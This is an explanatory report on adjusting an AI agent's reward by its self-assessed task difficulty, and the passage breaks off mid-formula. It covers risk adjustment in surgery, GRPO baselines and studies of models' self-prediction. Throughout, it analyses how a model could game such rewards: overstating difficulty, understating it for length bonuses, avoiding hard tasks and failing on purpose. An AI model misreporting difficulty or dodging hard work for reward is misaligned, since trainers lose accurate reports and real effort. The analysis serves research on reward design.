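# Using an AI Model's Own Difficulty Assessments to Adjust Its Reward

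## Why difficulty matters when an AI agent is rewarded by results

Developers train many AI agents by rewarding results. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program. A checker scores the outcome, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score depends on both how well the agent worked and how hard the task was, and failing a nearly impossible task earns the same 0 as failing a trivial one. An agent that has some choice of tasks can therefore raise its score without improving, by avoiding hard ones.

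The usual remedy is to adjust the reward by comparing each result with the result expected on a task of that difficulty. Difficulty here means one minus the probability that this particular model, at full effort, succeeds at this particular task, so a task at which the model would succeed nine times in ten has a difficulty of 0.1. A problem that people find hard may be easy for a model, and a long task is not necessarily difficult. Whoever sets the reward needs an estimate of difficulty, and the agent may be able to estimate it more accurately than they can, so one proposal is to use the agent's own assessment. However, an agent whose reward rises with the difficulty it reports has an incentive to exaggerate.

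### Risk adjustment for surgeons and insurers

The same problem arose in health care decades earlier. New York's Department of Health began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them than an equally skilled surgeon who accepts healthier ones, so raw death rates reward surgeons for avoiding severe cases. Both states therefore published risk-adjusted death rates, which correct for recorded differences between patients.

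Insurers face a similar temptation. In the American Medicare Advantage programme, the government pays private insurers a set amount for each person they enrol. If that amount were the same for everyone, insurers would profit most by enrolling healthy people. According to *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from the health-policy organisation KFF, the programme counters this by paying more for enrollees whose recorded diagnoses predict higher spending, but this also gives insurers a reason to record more diagnoses.

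Risk adjustment reduces the temptation to select healthier patients, but some selection remains. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It measured severity by a patient's hospital spending and hospital days in the year before admission. After the two states began publishing hospital results, the severity of bypass patients there fell by between 3.74 and 5.30 percent relative to the other states. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals have little room to select because they arrive as emergencies, showed no such decline. The sorting did some good, because teaching hospitals came to treat sicker heart attack patients. But among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points,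 on a base of 9.4 percent. A similar problem remains in Medicare Advantage, where KFF reports that people who enrol still cost less, on average, than their risk scores predict.

### What the agent may know and the scorer does not

Surgeons may still select patients even when the published figures correct for severity. One explanation that Dranove and colleagues offer is that analysts can adjust only for what they observe, and a surgeon is likely to know more than even a detailed database holds. For example, two patients may both have diabetes on record while one has a far more severe case. A surgeon who can tell them apart can take the patient who will do better than the record predicts.

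The same paper gives two other explanations that don't require private information. Mediocre surgeons get almost the same results as excellent ones on healthy patients, so treating healthy patients hides the difference in skill. Outcomes also vary more among very sick patients, and a few deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, so a cautious surgeon may avoid these patients even if the adjustment is right on average. The fall in severity is therefore consistent with an information gap but doesn't prove one.

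An AI agent may likewise know things about a task's difficulty that its trainer does not. A trainer who adjusts for difficulty from outside relies on recorded features, such as a problem's subject, length and source, and perhaps a difficulty rating by people. An agent that has started on the task may have found that the file it needs is missing, or that the bug is in a part of the program it cannot open. Whether language models actually have this extra knowledge of their own chances of success is an empirical question that evidence about surgeons cannot settle.

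If they do, the trainer could use the agent's assessment to supply the missing information. The model may state how difficult a task is with a label, a rating or a probability of success. A researcher may also compute the model's assessment from its internal activations, or infer it from the results of its attempts.

In the standard model of contract theory, the economic theory of payment by results, a principal pays an agent whose choice of action she cannot see. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) survey the field in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, and one of their examples is a company that pays an AI marketing agent by profit or audience engagement. Outcomes are imperfect evidence of what the agent did. In their worked example, a moderately costly action leads to a middling or a very good outcome with equal probability, while a costlier action leads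 to the very good outcome five times in six, so a principal who sees a middling outcome cannot be sure which action the agent took. Such a contract is meant to get the agent to exert effort. Dütting and colleagues assign the separate problem of getting an agent to report truthfully to the neighbouring field of mechanism design. A reward that relies on the agent's own account of difficulty has to solve both problems at once.

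### Reinforcement learning, baselines and groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning is the method by which developers turn scores into changes in a model. The vocabulary is small. The policy is the model under training, considered as a source of responses: for a given prompt it assigns a probability to every response it could produce. The trainer samples one or more attempts from the policy, a checker or a second model gives each attempt a reward, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general shape of the update, which for a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$ comes to

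$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to the response. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, the reward one would expect anyway. The difference $R - b$ is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

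Subtracting a baseline, such as a model's expected score, from the actual score is the same arithmetic as risk adjustment, which subtracts a hospital's expected death rate from its actual one. In reinforcement learning, though, the usual purpose is to reduce noise. A baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so pushing every response up equally has no net effect.

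*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a now common method that uses the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline. The trainer samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so before the division each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that the model learns nothing from a question if all eight attempts fail, because there is no success to imitate, or if all eight succeed, because there is no failure to move away from.

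With rewards of 0 and 1, the group average is the share of attempts that succeeded, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes. This share is the model's pass rate on the task, so GRPO already adjusts for difficulty using observed attempts, without the model having to report anything. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) says that the group average "reduces the influence of problem difficulty". However, the pass rate describes how the policy currently behaves, which matches difficulty as defined above only if the model is trying as hard as it can. The method also needs several attempts at the identical task. A surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient eight times, and many jobs that people might give an AI agent, such as a week of work on a live system, are almost as hard to repeat.

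### Two tasks that look alike

Suppose an agent meets two equally common kinds of task that look identical to its trainer. At full effort, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on the easy kind and 0.4 on the hard kind. The best benchmark the trainer can use for both is the overall success rate, 0.65.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success at full effort | 0.9 | 0.4 |
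| Difficulty | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average reward with a common benchmark of 0.65 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average reward with a benchmark equal to the true probability | 0 | 0 |

With the common benchmark, the agent's reward averages 0.25 on the easy task and −0.25 on the hard one, though it works equally well on both. Using each task's true probability of success as the benchmark removes this difference. The agent still loses reward if it makes less effort. If it slackens on the hard task and succeeds only one time in five, its average reward there drops to −0.2.

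The two tasks have the same average adjusted reward, but the hard task's rewards are more spread out. The easy task gives +0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a rare failure, a standard deviation of 0.3. The hard task gives +0.6 for a success and −0.4 for a failure, a standard deviation of 0.49. A cautious surgeon might therefore still prefer the easy case. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average, so the spread matters less for a model trained that way.

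### When reward levels across tasks matter

The gap between +0.25 and −0.25 does the most harm when the agent can decline tasks. If declining earns 0, the best policy under the common benchmark is to accept every easy task and refuse every hard one. Out of 100 tasks, an agent that attempts everything succeeds at about 65. An agent that refuses the hard half succeeds at about 45, which is 20 fewer, but its record looks better because it succeeds at 90 percent of the tasks it attempts.

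When an agent chooses between tasks rather than deciding whether to decline one, a common benchmark makes no difference. Subtracting 0.65 from both scores still leaves the easy task half a point ahead. Only a benchmark that differs between the tasks can close that gap.

Differences in task difficulty also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents are equally capable, but 80 percent of the first agent's tasks are easy, compared with 20 percent of the second's. If the first succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks and the second on 50 percent, the first looks better only because its tasks are easier.

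Levels matter much less when the trainer assigns the tasks and compares attempts only within a single prompt. The agent cannot switch from a hard task to an easy one, so it can only learn which responses to the given prompt do better than others. Even a badly chosen benchmark, if shared by all attempts at the prompt, would add noise without changing the average direction of learning, because of the property of baselines described above. That property fails if the benchmark depends on the response, as it would if the model wrote its own difficulty estimate as part of the answer.

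Difficulty still matters in group-based training because it affects how much the model learns from each task. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of $G$ attempts at a task with success probability $p$ is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this probability is 43 percent on the easy task in the example and under 2 percent on the hard one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another distortion. It gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because their standard deviations are small. The paper fixes this by dropping the division.

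The group average is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that keeping only the groups with mixed results biases the advantages, and that the bias depends on the prompt's difficulty. In the example, the easy task's mixed groups of eight have an average success rate of about 0.82, while its true rate is 0.9.

The more important exception is a prompt that leaves the agent a choice. Suppose one prompt offers both tasks and the policy picks each half the time. The group average will be about 0.65, and on average, attempts at the easy task will score 0.25 above it and attempts at the hard task 0.25 below. Attempts at both tasks are again measured against the same benchmark, this time within a single group, so training pushes the model towards the easy task. An open-ended assignment has this structure if the agent decides what to work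 on or how ambitious a solution to try.

Current models make consistent choices between tasks when allowed to choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and had each model choose one and start work on it. At equal output length, the models tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. The models also broadly agreed on which occupations' tasks they favoured, ranking technical and scientific services highest and real estate lowest. But the researchers did not vary the probability of success or train any model on a reward, so their results do not show that training by results teaches a model to avoid hard tasks.

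## What a model's own assessment of difficulty is, and how accurate it is

A model's stated estimate of a task's difficulty, its internal states and the results of its repeated attempts can give different assessments of that difficulty. The model would also have to do something different to change each one, which matters once its reward depends on the assessment.

### Three sources of self-assessed difficulty

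| | Stated difficulty | Internal difficulty signal | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | The model, in words or numbers | A researcher, from the model's activations or output probabilities | The trainer, by sampling attempts and checking them |
| When it is available | Before, during or after the task | Once the model has read the task | After several attempts at the same task |
| What would change it | Writing a different answer | Different activations, which training can bring about | Trying less hard, or failing on purpose |

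Stated difficulty is the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to alter, because the model can raise it by writing a higher number without changing anything else about its work.

Researchers often get an internal difficulty signal from a probe, a small, usually linear predictor trained on the model's hidden activations for tasks whose results are already known. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applies probes before the model starts writing its answer. Training changes the parameters that produce the activations, so a reward tied to the signal may change the signal too, even though the model can't edit its activations the way it edits a sentence.

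A model can lower its pass rate only by failing more often, and it loses the reward for a success each time it does. But the pass rate is noisy. If the true probability of success is 0.4, the pass rate over eight attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so two successes and five successes are both ordinary results.

### Difficulty for a model, difficulty for people, and effort

People's ratings are a poor substitute for any of these sources, because models and people find different things hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. On the 43 puzzles where all three human judgments were wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting was right 72.5 percent of the time. The researchers examined these puzzles by hand and could not find a single cause. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a much smaller model,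 was right on the same puzzles 10.1 percent of the time, so their difficulty depends heavily on which model attempts them.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), another study of word puzzles, reports the opposite mismatch. More than 80 percent of human solvers found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", but the models missed them more than 92 percent of the time.

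Broader comparisons suggest that these cases are not isolated. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. On most datasets, these estimates had little or no positive correlation with human measures of difficulty, such as expert ratings. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), on the topics that were hardest for models, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores stayed close to chance at every level. On those topics, a trainer could learn almost nothing from a "beginner" label about a model's chances of answering correctly.

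The effort a task needs is also distinct from the model's chance of getting it right. A model may do a lot of work on a long routine calculation and still almost always get it right, but it may well get an obscure date wrong after hardly any work. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the effort that tasks took them. The effort rating was usually the best predictor of failure on tasks that needed complex reasoning, while ratings of confidence or ability were better predictors on factual recall. A model's request for a larger budget may therefore reflect more work rather than a lower chance of success.

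### Predicting success before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models' stated assessments directly in three experiments on programming tasks. The first used 1,140 short Python problems and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem, warned that a later failure would be very costly, and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. The model attempted the problem in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model that reasons first could solve the problem before predicting whether it can.

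They measured the model's overconfidence and discrimination. Overconfidence is the average predicted probability of success minus the share of tasks the model solved. Discrimination is the ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. They measured it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

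A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. In the earlier example, a model succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.4 on equally common hard ones. If it states 0.95 and 0.7, its predictions average 0.825 against a true rate of 0.65, so it is overconfident by 0.175, but it still ranks the tasks correctly. If it states 0.65 for both, it isn't overconfident on average, but its estimates are no more useful than the common benchmark. Even a model that stated 0.9 and 0.4 exactly would reach an AUROC of only about 0.77, because it fails some easy tasks and succeeds on some hard ones. A modest AUROC can therefore result from chance in the outcomes as well as from poor self-knowledge.

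All the models were overconfident, though most discriminated better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell as general capability rose. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The second experiment attached stakes to the estimates. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time, and the model saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding whether to accept the next. Each contract paid \$1 for a correct solution and charged \$1 for a wrong one. The model had an even chance of being given a task it could solve, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

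Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It became more selective without getting better at telling the tasks apart. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, despite having failed half the tasks.

Given their estimates, though, the models decided sensibly. Each accepted contracts above a fairly consistent threshold of stated probability, much as a slightly cautious maximiser of expected gain would. Barkan and colleagues take this as support for the view that the stated probabilities are the ones that guide the models' choices. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt asked for the probability and then the decision in the same line of output. A model could produce the same pattern by matching its decision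 to the number it had just written.

If a model's difficulty estimates guide its choice of tasks, an untrained model is likely to accept too many hard ones. Training that rewards results without adjusting for difficulty would push it to accept fewer.

### Predicting success during the task

If an agent learns more about a task as it works, its estimates should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, on 499 tasks that involved fixing reported bugs in real software. Ten models (five from OpenAI and five Claude models) could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of solving the task.

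Most of the results went against that expectation. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, on average, as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose in the early steps and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, which eventually made the difference less clear. Most OpenAI models improved their discrimination modestly. Reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

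Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test on 100 harder software tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success. Before work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99 percent, but it solved only 22 percent of the tasks. A trainer can hardly tell tasks apart by their estimates when nearly all of them are close to 100 percent. The AUROC of these early estimates was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. These figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95 percent interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

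In this study, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through the task to 17 percent at the three-quarter mark, while its true success rate was 27 percent. The size of the drop gave little indication of whether an attempt would succeed, and was slightly larger on the attempts that succeeded than on those that failed.

The two studies used different models, tasks and assessors, so it is hard to say why confidence moved in opposite directions. In both, seeing more of the work did not reliably help a model tell success from failure. This weakens the case for relying on what an agent learns partway through, at least if the agent has to express it as a percentage.

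### Asking for something other than confidence

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that asking models to rate difficulty gave little useful information on problems from a graduate economics exam. The models rated each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They used the whole scale, with an average rating of 5.88, and recognised the very hardest problems, but on the rest their ratings barely tracked their own success. Adding a piece of misleading information did the most damage on the problems the models had rated easy.

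Bhattacharyya and colleagues had more success with ratings of effort and ability. They gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from coding to emotion recognition. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other qualities from 1 to 10. For proprietary models, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) on standard tasks and 6.7 on hard ones. For open models, the gains were 8.4 and 8.9 points. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of the other ratings, because confidence is one of the seven and the best of them cannot score below it. But the best rating was usually effort or ability, while ratings such as pleasantness added little. Effort ratings were also the least optimistic.

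A rating given after the answer comes too late for some uses, so the researchers also let models reflect before answering hard questions and decline to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was correct 28.2 percent of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was correct on 35.2 percent of the questions it answered after reflecting on its confidence, and 39.4 percent after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 52.4 percent to at most 53.2 percent. Its ratings were informative about whether it would answer correctly, but it didn't use them to decide when to decline.

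To use an effort rating of 7 in a reward, a trainer would first have to convert it to a probability of success by checking how often the model succeeded on past tasks it rated 7. That probability would differ between reasoning and recall tasks.

### Training a model to assess itself

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, studied how well models predict their own behaviour, including their accuracy on a question and whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. They compared each model's predictions with a baseline that uses only the model's overall behaviour, such as its average accuracy. A score of 0 means the model's predictions are no better than the baseline, and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147. Developers can train a model to make better estimates.

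In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the wrong answer to a question in all five sampled attempts. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed it the question and the official answer and asked how likely its own answer was to match. The model wrote that it might lean towards the answer it had in fact given, but still estimated a 60 percent chance of being right.

Reinforcement learning improved the overall score of all three open models that Zeng and colleagues trained. For numerical questions, the reward was $1-(r-g)^2$, where $r$ is the model's estimate and $g$ is the rate measured from its behaviour, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. They then tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, and found no consistent advantage. On one task, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did.

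If a second model can estimate the agent's chances as well as the agent can, a trainer could ask the second model instead of the agent, because the second model's reward doesn't depend on the answer. But that test used fairly small models and short text questions, so it doesn't cover an agent that has spent an hour inside a system no other model has seen.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to state its chance of eventual success at each step of longer tasks. The repeated attempts in group-based training already provide the correct answers for these estimates. According to the paper, this training turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of the outcome across several environments.

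Both of these methods compare the model's estimates with what it actually does. The method that Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, propose does without that comparison. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. Its reward is the share of the eight judgments that agree with the majority:

$$r(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i=\mathrm{Maj}\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}\right],\qquad k=8.$$

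Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th judgment of task $x$. If six of the eight judgments are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. If all eight are "feasible", the reward is 1, even if the model would fail the task every time. The reward thus favours consistent judgments, whether or not they are accurate.

After 30 rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the main test rose from 33.56 to 42.99 percent, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 39.22 to 48.29. Llama's headline gain of 28 percent is relative, and equals about nine percentage points. The test checks whether a model's later judgment of a task agrees with the one it made when inventing the task, so it measures consistency. Both models also improved on an external benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, where a combined measure of precision and recall rose by about seven points for Llama and six for Qwen. But a model may be unable to answer a question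 that has an answer, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how difficult a question is for that model.

The models also earned the reward without learning about themselves. Kale and Dhami noticed that the models drifted towards tasks that were too simple or too complex, with wording that made agreement likely. For instance, a text-only model can easily agree with itself that it can't produce a video. They added filters that removed tasks with such keywords, along with near-duplicates and garbled text.

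### Error, bias and misstatement

Suppose a task has a true difficulty of 0.4 and a model reports 0.6. Three different causes could produce this same report. The model may have made an honest error on this task. It may have a systematic bias, such as rating every task 0.2 too high. Or it may have had information that implied 0.4, but learned in training to report 0.6 because higher numbers earned more reward.

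Let $d$ be the true difficulty, $\hat d$ the difficulty that the model's own information implies, and $r$ now the difficulty it states. Then

$$r-d=(\hat d-d)+(r-\hat d).$$

The first bracket contains errors and biases in what the model knows, and the second contains misstatement. A trainer can estimate $d$ from repeated attempts and can read $r$, but cannot observe $\hat d$ directly. It isn't clear that a language model has a single $\hat d$. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not match any "true confidence" behind its decisions. Misstatement in this sense doesn't require an intention to deceive, because an optimiser reinforces whichever reports came with higher reward.

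Collecting many reports helps only partly. Honest errors in both directions tend to cancel out over many tasks, which exposes any consistent shift. But that shift could come from a bias or a learned misstatement, and to tell them apart the trainer has to change the reward and see whether the reports change with it.

The starting point matters here because untrained models are overconfident, so they state too little difficulty. Upcoding runs in the opposite direction. A reward that pays for higher stated difficulty would at first move the reports towards the truth, as in this continuation of the two-task example:

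| | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difficulty | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Stated before the new reward | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Stated after the new reward | 0.225 | 0.475 | 0.35 |

The new reward has added 0.175 to every report. The model has learned nothing new about either task, and it now rates the easy one at more than twice its true difficulty. But the average report is now exactly right, so a trainer who checks only the average would conclude that the model has become well calibrated. Further training in the same direction would push the average report above the true average, but by then half of the inflation could have gone unnoticed.

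The same problem affects statistical corrections. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that maps GPT's stated probabilities to its actual results, which reduced the calibration error of its estimates of finished work from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a curve stays accurate only while the model reports probabilities as it did when the researchers fitted the curve, and a new reward can change how the model reports them.

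A model's stated difficulty can rise during training without the model misstating it, because training might make its self-assessment more accurate or change which tasks it can do. One way to test whether the reward caused the rise is to train two copies of the model on the same tasks, with a reward that depends on stated difficulty for only one of them. If that copy reports more difficulty than the other, and both have the same pass rates at full effort, the reward caused the difference.

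## Ways a self-assessed difficulty can enter the reward

A trainer can use a model's assessment of difficulty to set the benchmark, the weight on the result, the length or time the agent may use, or whether the result counts. This choice determines which misstatements increase the model's reward. Under some rules, a model gains by calling a task easier than it is.

### Four forms

Let $s$ be the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), $r$ the stated difficulty and $R$ the reward. The examples use the same two tasks as before, with true difficulties of 0.1 and 0.6.

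The simplest form subtracts a benchmark equal to the stated probability of success:

$$R = s-(1-r).$$

If the model reports difficulty honestly, its reward averages 0 on both tasks. Overstating a task's difficulty raises the reward by exactly the amount of the overstatement. A model that rates the easy task's difficulty at 0.6 averages +0.5 on it.

A trainer can also weight the result, so that success on a harder task earns more:

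$$R=\frac{s}{1-r}.$$

With honest reports, every task the model has some chance of solving earns an average reward of 1. The model can also gain here by overstating difficulty: calling the easy task 0.6 raises its average reward from 1 to 2.25. The incentive changes if the trainer scores a failure as −1, because a larger weight then increases the penalty for failure as well as the reward for success. The model gains by overstating the difficulty of tasks it solves more than half the time and understating the difficulty of tasks it usually fails, so in the example it would do best to call the easy task hard and the hard task easy.

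The third form grants an allowance of length, time or money that grows with stated difficulty, and charges the agent for going over it:

$$R = s-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\ \ell-B(r)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the amount the agent uses, $B(r)$ is the allowance and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of excess. Overstating difficulty increases the reward only until the allowance covers what the agent would use, unless spare allowance also improves its chance of success. But many allowance rules also reward the agent for using less, and if that reward is large enough, understating difficulty can increase the total reward instead.

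The last form exempts cases that the agent declares too hard:

$$R=\begin{cases}s-b & \text{if } r<\tau,\\ 0 & \text{if } r\ge\tau.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the common benchmark $b$ is 0.65 and the exemption starts at a stated difficulty $\tau$ of 0.5. A task of difficulty 0.4 averages −0.05 if it counts, so the model gains by overstating its difficulty as 0.5. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.35 removes this incentive, because the exemption then covers exactly the tasks on which the model expects to fall short of the benchmark. However, the model now earns 0 on every hard task whether it tries or not. If the exemption instead cancels only failures and lets successes count, the model gains by declaring every task too hard. The easy task, for example, averages +0.315 under this exemption, compared with +0.25 when it counts normally.

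In group-based training with GRPO, benchmarks and weights are useful mainly when a prompt offers a choice of tasks. If the model states the same difficulty in every attempt at a task, GRPO's normalisation cancels both adjustments. If the stated difficulties differ, the adjustments mostly reward the report itself. Of two successful attempts at the same task, the one with the higher stated difficulty gets the larger advantage.

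Researchers have trained several systems in which the model's own declaration affects its reward, mostly through an allowance for length. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on simple questions, and the designers wanted to save computation by keeping answers short unless length helps. They were not trying to give equal credit for equal work on easy and hard tasks. The experiments therefore provide evidence about what happens to a declaration once a reward depends on it, but they do not test whether such a reward stops a model from avoiding hard work.

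### AdaCtrl: declaring a question easy or hard

In *AdaCtrl*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin each answer to a mathematics problem with the tag [Easy] or [Hard]. The tag then influences how long the model reasons. They first fine-tuned the model on 8,000 worked examples. Half were problems rated easier in the data set, with an [Easy] tag and the model's own short answers. The other half were harder problems, with a [Hard] tag and long answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. They then used reinforcement learning on 30,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each.

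The reward in this stage has three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{length}}.$$

- The outcome term is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
- The tag term is 1 if the tag matches a label that the trainer works out from the pass rate, 0 if it doesn't match and −1 if the tag is missing. The label is "easy" if the pass rate over the 16 attempts exceeds a set threshold, and "hard" otherwise.
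- The length term is 0 for answers tagged [Hard]. For answers tagged [Easy] it is $\tfrac12\bigl(1+\cos(\pi\ell/L)\bigr)$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is the length of the longest answer in the group. It falls from almost 1 for a very short answer to 0 for the longest.

To see which tag pays, hold correctness fixed and add up the weighted tag and length terms:

| Tag and length of the answer | Question labelled easy | Question labelled hard | Any question, without the tag term |
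|---|---|---|---|
| [Easy], close to zero length | almost 1 | almost 0.5 | almost 0.5 |
| [Easy], half the group's maximum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [Easy], the group's maximum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| [Hard], any length | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

On a question labelled hard, the honest tag earns 0.5. [Easy] earns 0.25 at half the maximum length and approaches 0.5 only as the length approaches zero. Without the tag term, [Easy] would earn more than the honest tag except on the longest answer in the group, where the two would tie. The length bonus therefore encourages the model to understate difficulty, the reverse of upcoding, and the tag term counteracts that incentive.

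In practice, the tag affects accuracy as well as length. Huang and colleagues tested this by supplying the tag themselves on problems from AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition. Answers averaged 896 tokens and 10.0 percent accuracy with [Easy], and 16,115 tokens and 22.1 percent accuracy with [Hard]. Each answer that changes from wrong to right gains 2 points, so the difference in accuracy raises the average outcome term by about 0.24.

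The loss in accuracy alone would not have made the model tag honestly. A 900-token answer in a group whose longest runs to 16,000 tokens earns a length bonus of almost 0.5, about twice what the model loses in accuracy. With the tag term included, a very short [Easy] answer and an honest [Hard] one earn nearly the same from tag and length combined, so the [Hard] answer earns more on average because it is more often correct. On a question that the model fails either way, the honest tag has almost no advantage, because even a wrong answer can earn the length bonus.

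The tag can also affect the label used to check it. Suppose a model solves a question only when it reasons at length. If most of its attempts carry the [Hard] tag, many will succeed, and the pass rate may rise above the threshold. The label then becomes "easy", and the [Hard] tag counts as wrong even though it led to the successes. This report's definition of difficulty avoids this circularity by assuming full effort, but AdaCtrl's label depends on the model's mix of short and long attempts.

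After training, the model tagged more than 99 percent of GSM8K's primary-school word problems as easy, along with 76.2 percent of the problems in MATH500, a mixed set. It tagged most AIME problems as hard. These proportions follow the overall difficulty of each set, but they don't show whether individual problems were tagged correctly.

Most of the reduction in AdaCtrl's answer length came from the worked examples it was trained on, not from rewarding the model's declaration of difficulty. AdaCtrl's answers were 62 percent shorter on MATH500 and 91 percent shorter on GSM8K than those of a comparison model, with higher accuracy on both. But that model had learned only from DeepSeek-R1's long answers before its reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues also trained a model on the same mixture of short and long examples as AdaCtrl, then rewarded it only for correct answers. AdaCtrl's answers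 were 16 percent shorter than this second model's on MATH500, 6 percent shorter on GSM8K and about the same length on AIME.

Accuracy improved by 0.3 to 4.6 points over the closer comparison. The largest gains were on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each, so 4.6 points is between one and two problems, averaged over eight runs.

### SelfBudgeter: naming a token budget

*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model give a token budget, rather than a tag, before it writes its solution. The budget is an estimate of effort rather than difficulty, but the incentives are similar to those of any allowance.

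The reward includes a bonus for staying within the budget and a penalty of 0.4 if the budget exceeds a cap. If the original model solved the question before training, the cap is the length of that solution. If it failed, there is no cap, because nobody knows how long a correct answer needs to be.

The payment depends on the budget $B$, the actual length $\ell$ and a tolerance $\alpha$. If the length differs from the budget by more than a share $\alpha$ of the budget, the model gets the minimum: 0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Within the tolerance it gets

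$$m+\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,|\ell-\ell^*|}{2\alpha B}\right),$$

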